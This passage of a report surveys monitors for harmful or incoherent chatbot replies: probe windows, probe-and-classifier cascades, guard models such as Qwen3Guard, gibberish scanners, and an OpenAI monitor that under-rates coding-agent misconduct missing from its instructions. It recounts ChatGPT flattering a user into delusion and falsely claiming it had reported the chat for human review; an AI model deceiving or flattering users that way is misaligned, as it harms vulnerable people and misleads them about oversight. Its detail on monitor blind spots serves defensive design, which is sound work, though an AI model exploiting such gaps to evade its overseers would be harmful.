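| Highest score from each of 20 scoring units, added up | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens hides a short harmful request. Taking the highest score causes false alarms, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance. The moving window avoids both problems. The three probes also differed in other ways, so the method of combining scores may not explain the whole difference in their results. Still, Google and Anthropic both settled on windows of 10 to 16 tokens, a reasonable starting point for a monitor that has to find a garbled passage in a long reply.

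Kramár and colleagues also broke down the false positives by type of prompt. Their preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier was much more expensive and flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7% of the same three groups. An operator who tested only ordinary prompts would have preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it was about twice as likely to flag a legitimate question about security.

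To choose thresholds, they gave a false positive on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack, reasoning that attacks are very rare. They also tried a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. Using the larger model for about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using it every time, though the margins of error were wide. A coherence monitor could work the same way, since a probe can flag a reply full of random words without the larger model.

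These findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so the live system's rates may differ.

### Open guard models

A guard model is a classifier, usually a small language model, that a company can run alongside any chatbot. Most open guard models check finished replies. Alibaba's Qwen team released one that checks text as it streams, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). This model classifies the user's prompt as a whole and then each token of the reply as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", according to *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai. Alibaba Cloud sells a filtering service based on the same technology.

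Qwen3Guard's harm categories cover some of the replies that a monitor for abrupt shifts needs to catch. Its category of unethical acts includes insults, threats and harassment, and another category covers encouragement of self-harm, so "Please die" should qualify under either. No category covers gibberish, irrelevant replies or replies in the wrong language.

The "controversial" label lets an operator choose between a strict mode, which treats such text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The better mode varies by test. The 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 69.5% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode on prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. It scores 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode on another dataset, Aegis. The model's average of 89.3% over seven sets of English prompts uses the better mode for each set. Using either mode throughout gives about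 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a competing model, PolyGuard. The choice matters less for replies, where the average is about 84%.

These tests contain many unsafe texts, so they are a poor measure of precision on ordinary traffic. The Qwen team also found that the streaming version was somewhat less accurate than the version that checks finished text.

*ProbGuard*, an open research tool, judges a reply even earlier. It uses the probabilities of the reply's early tokens to estimate whether the rest will be unsafe. It could stop a dangerous answer almost as soon as it begins, but would probably miss a reply that starts well and breaks down later.

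### Gibberish scanners

The released product closest to a coherence monitor is the gibberish scanner in LLM Guard, an open toolkit for filtering the inputs and outputs of language models. The security company Protect AI added the scanner in response to ChatGPT's nonsensical replies in February 2024. According to Protect AI's *Preventing LLM Meltdowns with LLM Guard*, the scanner flags nonsensical text and can block it. The definition covers strings of unconnected words, sentences full of grammatical errors, and text that looks coherent but makes no logical sense.

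The first two are realistic targets for a classifier that examines a text in isolation. The third is much harder. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for any of them. An operator would need at least the false positive rate on legitimate text that looks like gibberish, such as error logs, nonsense verse and lists of product codes.

Even a perfect gibberish scanner would miss text that makes sense on its own but doesn't fit the conversation, such as Gemini's message or a Thai sentence in an English chat.

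### An alarm with nobody to act on it

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), the episode left Brooks shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript of over a million words. He writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

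Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. He ran them on a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

Adler ran the classifiers after the event, and OpenAI has not said whether it was using them at the time. A working detector existed, but no alarm changed what ChatGPT told Brooks. OpenAI can evidently look for signs of trouble on a large scale. Raicu reports that in October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

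ChatGPT also falsely assured Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, as he had asked, and that the case was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review and has no information about automatic flags. When Brooks wrote to the company's support staff, the first replies gave generic advice, including how to change the name ChatGPT called him. An operator whose monitor sends alarms to people therefore has to make sure that those people can recognise a serious case and act on it.

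The example is weaker evidence about the classifiers' accuracy. It concerns drift in a single conversation. The classifiers flagged 85% of the messages there, which is informative only if they flag far fewer elsewhere. Agreement is often the right response, so they could flag many messages in ordinary conversations too.

### Applying these methods to abrupt shifts

The cascade should transfer well to coherence monitoring, partly because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best. A coherence monitor could pair a probe on activations with a model that receives only the text.

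Calibration on real traffic matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the old design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On live traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. The estimates from public data were of the right order of magnitude, but the one for the exchange classifier was more than twice the live rate. A shadow deployment would let developers correct such an error before any user lost a good reply.

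It could also provide estimates of precision and recall, which Anthropic's flag rate doesn't give. Reviewers could estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the flagged replies. If precision were as low as 1.8%, a sample of 200 would contain only about four real faults, which would be enough to show that most flags are false alarms. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed faults are scattered among millions of normal replies. The operator could insert artificial faults into stored conversations and count how many the monitor flags, but the resulting estimate would apply to real faults only to the extent that the artificial ones resembled them.

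Anthropic could write a constitution listing the specific kinds of weapons help it wanted to stop, and a language model can turn each one into thousands of training examples. The largest difference in detecting incoherent shifts is that no list can cover every way a reply might be out of place.

In a test by OpenAI, a monitor still detected most misconduct of a type missing from its instructions, but often underrated its severity. The GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, describes the monitor, which checks OpenAI's internal coding agents for misconduct and rates its severity from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated as level 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of runs. OpenAI then removed each example's type of misconduct from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but fewer than half as level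 3. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, most of those cases could have gone unreviewed.

Some abrupt shifts can be defined well enough for Anthropic's method. A constitution could forbid insults and threats aimed at the user, but allow comic roasts, quotations and villains' speeches that the user requested. The training data could include the same insult twice, once after a request for it and once in the middle of homework help, so that the classifier would have to use the conversation to tell them apart. The Qwen team similarly paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" to stop its classifier from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger.

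Garbled text should also be easy to produce. An operator could corrupt the token probabilities on a test server, much as the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic did by accident, and collect the output. Fluent but off-topic replies are the hardest to define, because almost any topic, including South African politics, is appropriate in some conversation. The training examples would therefore have to vary the conversation as widely as the replies.
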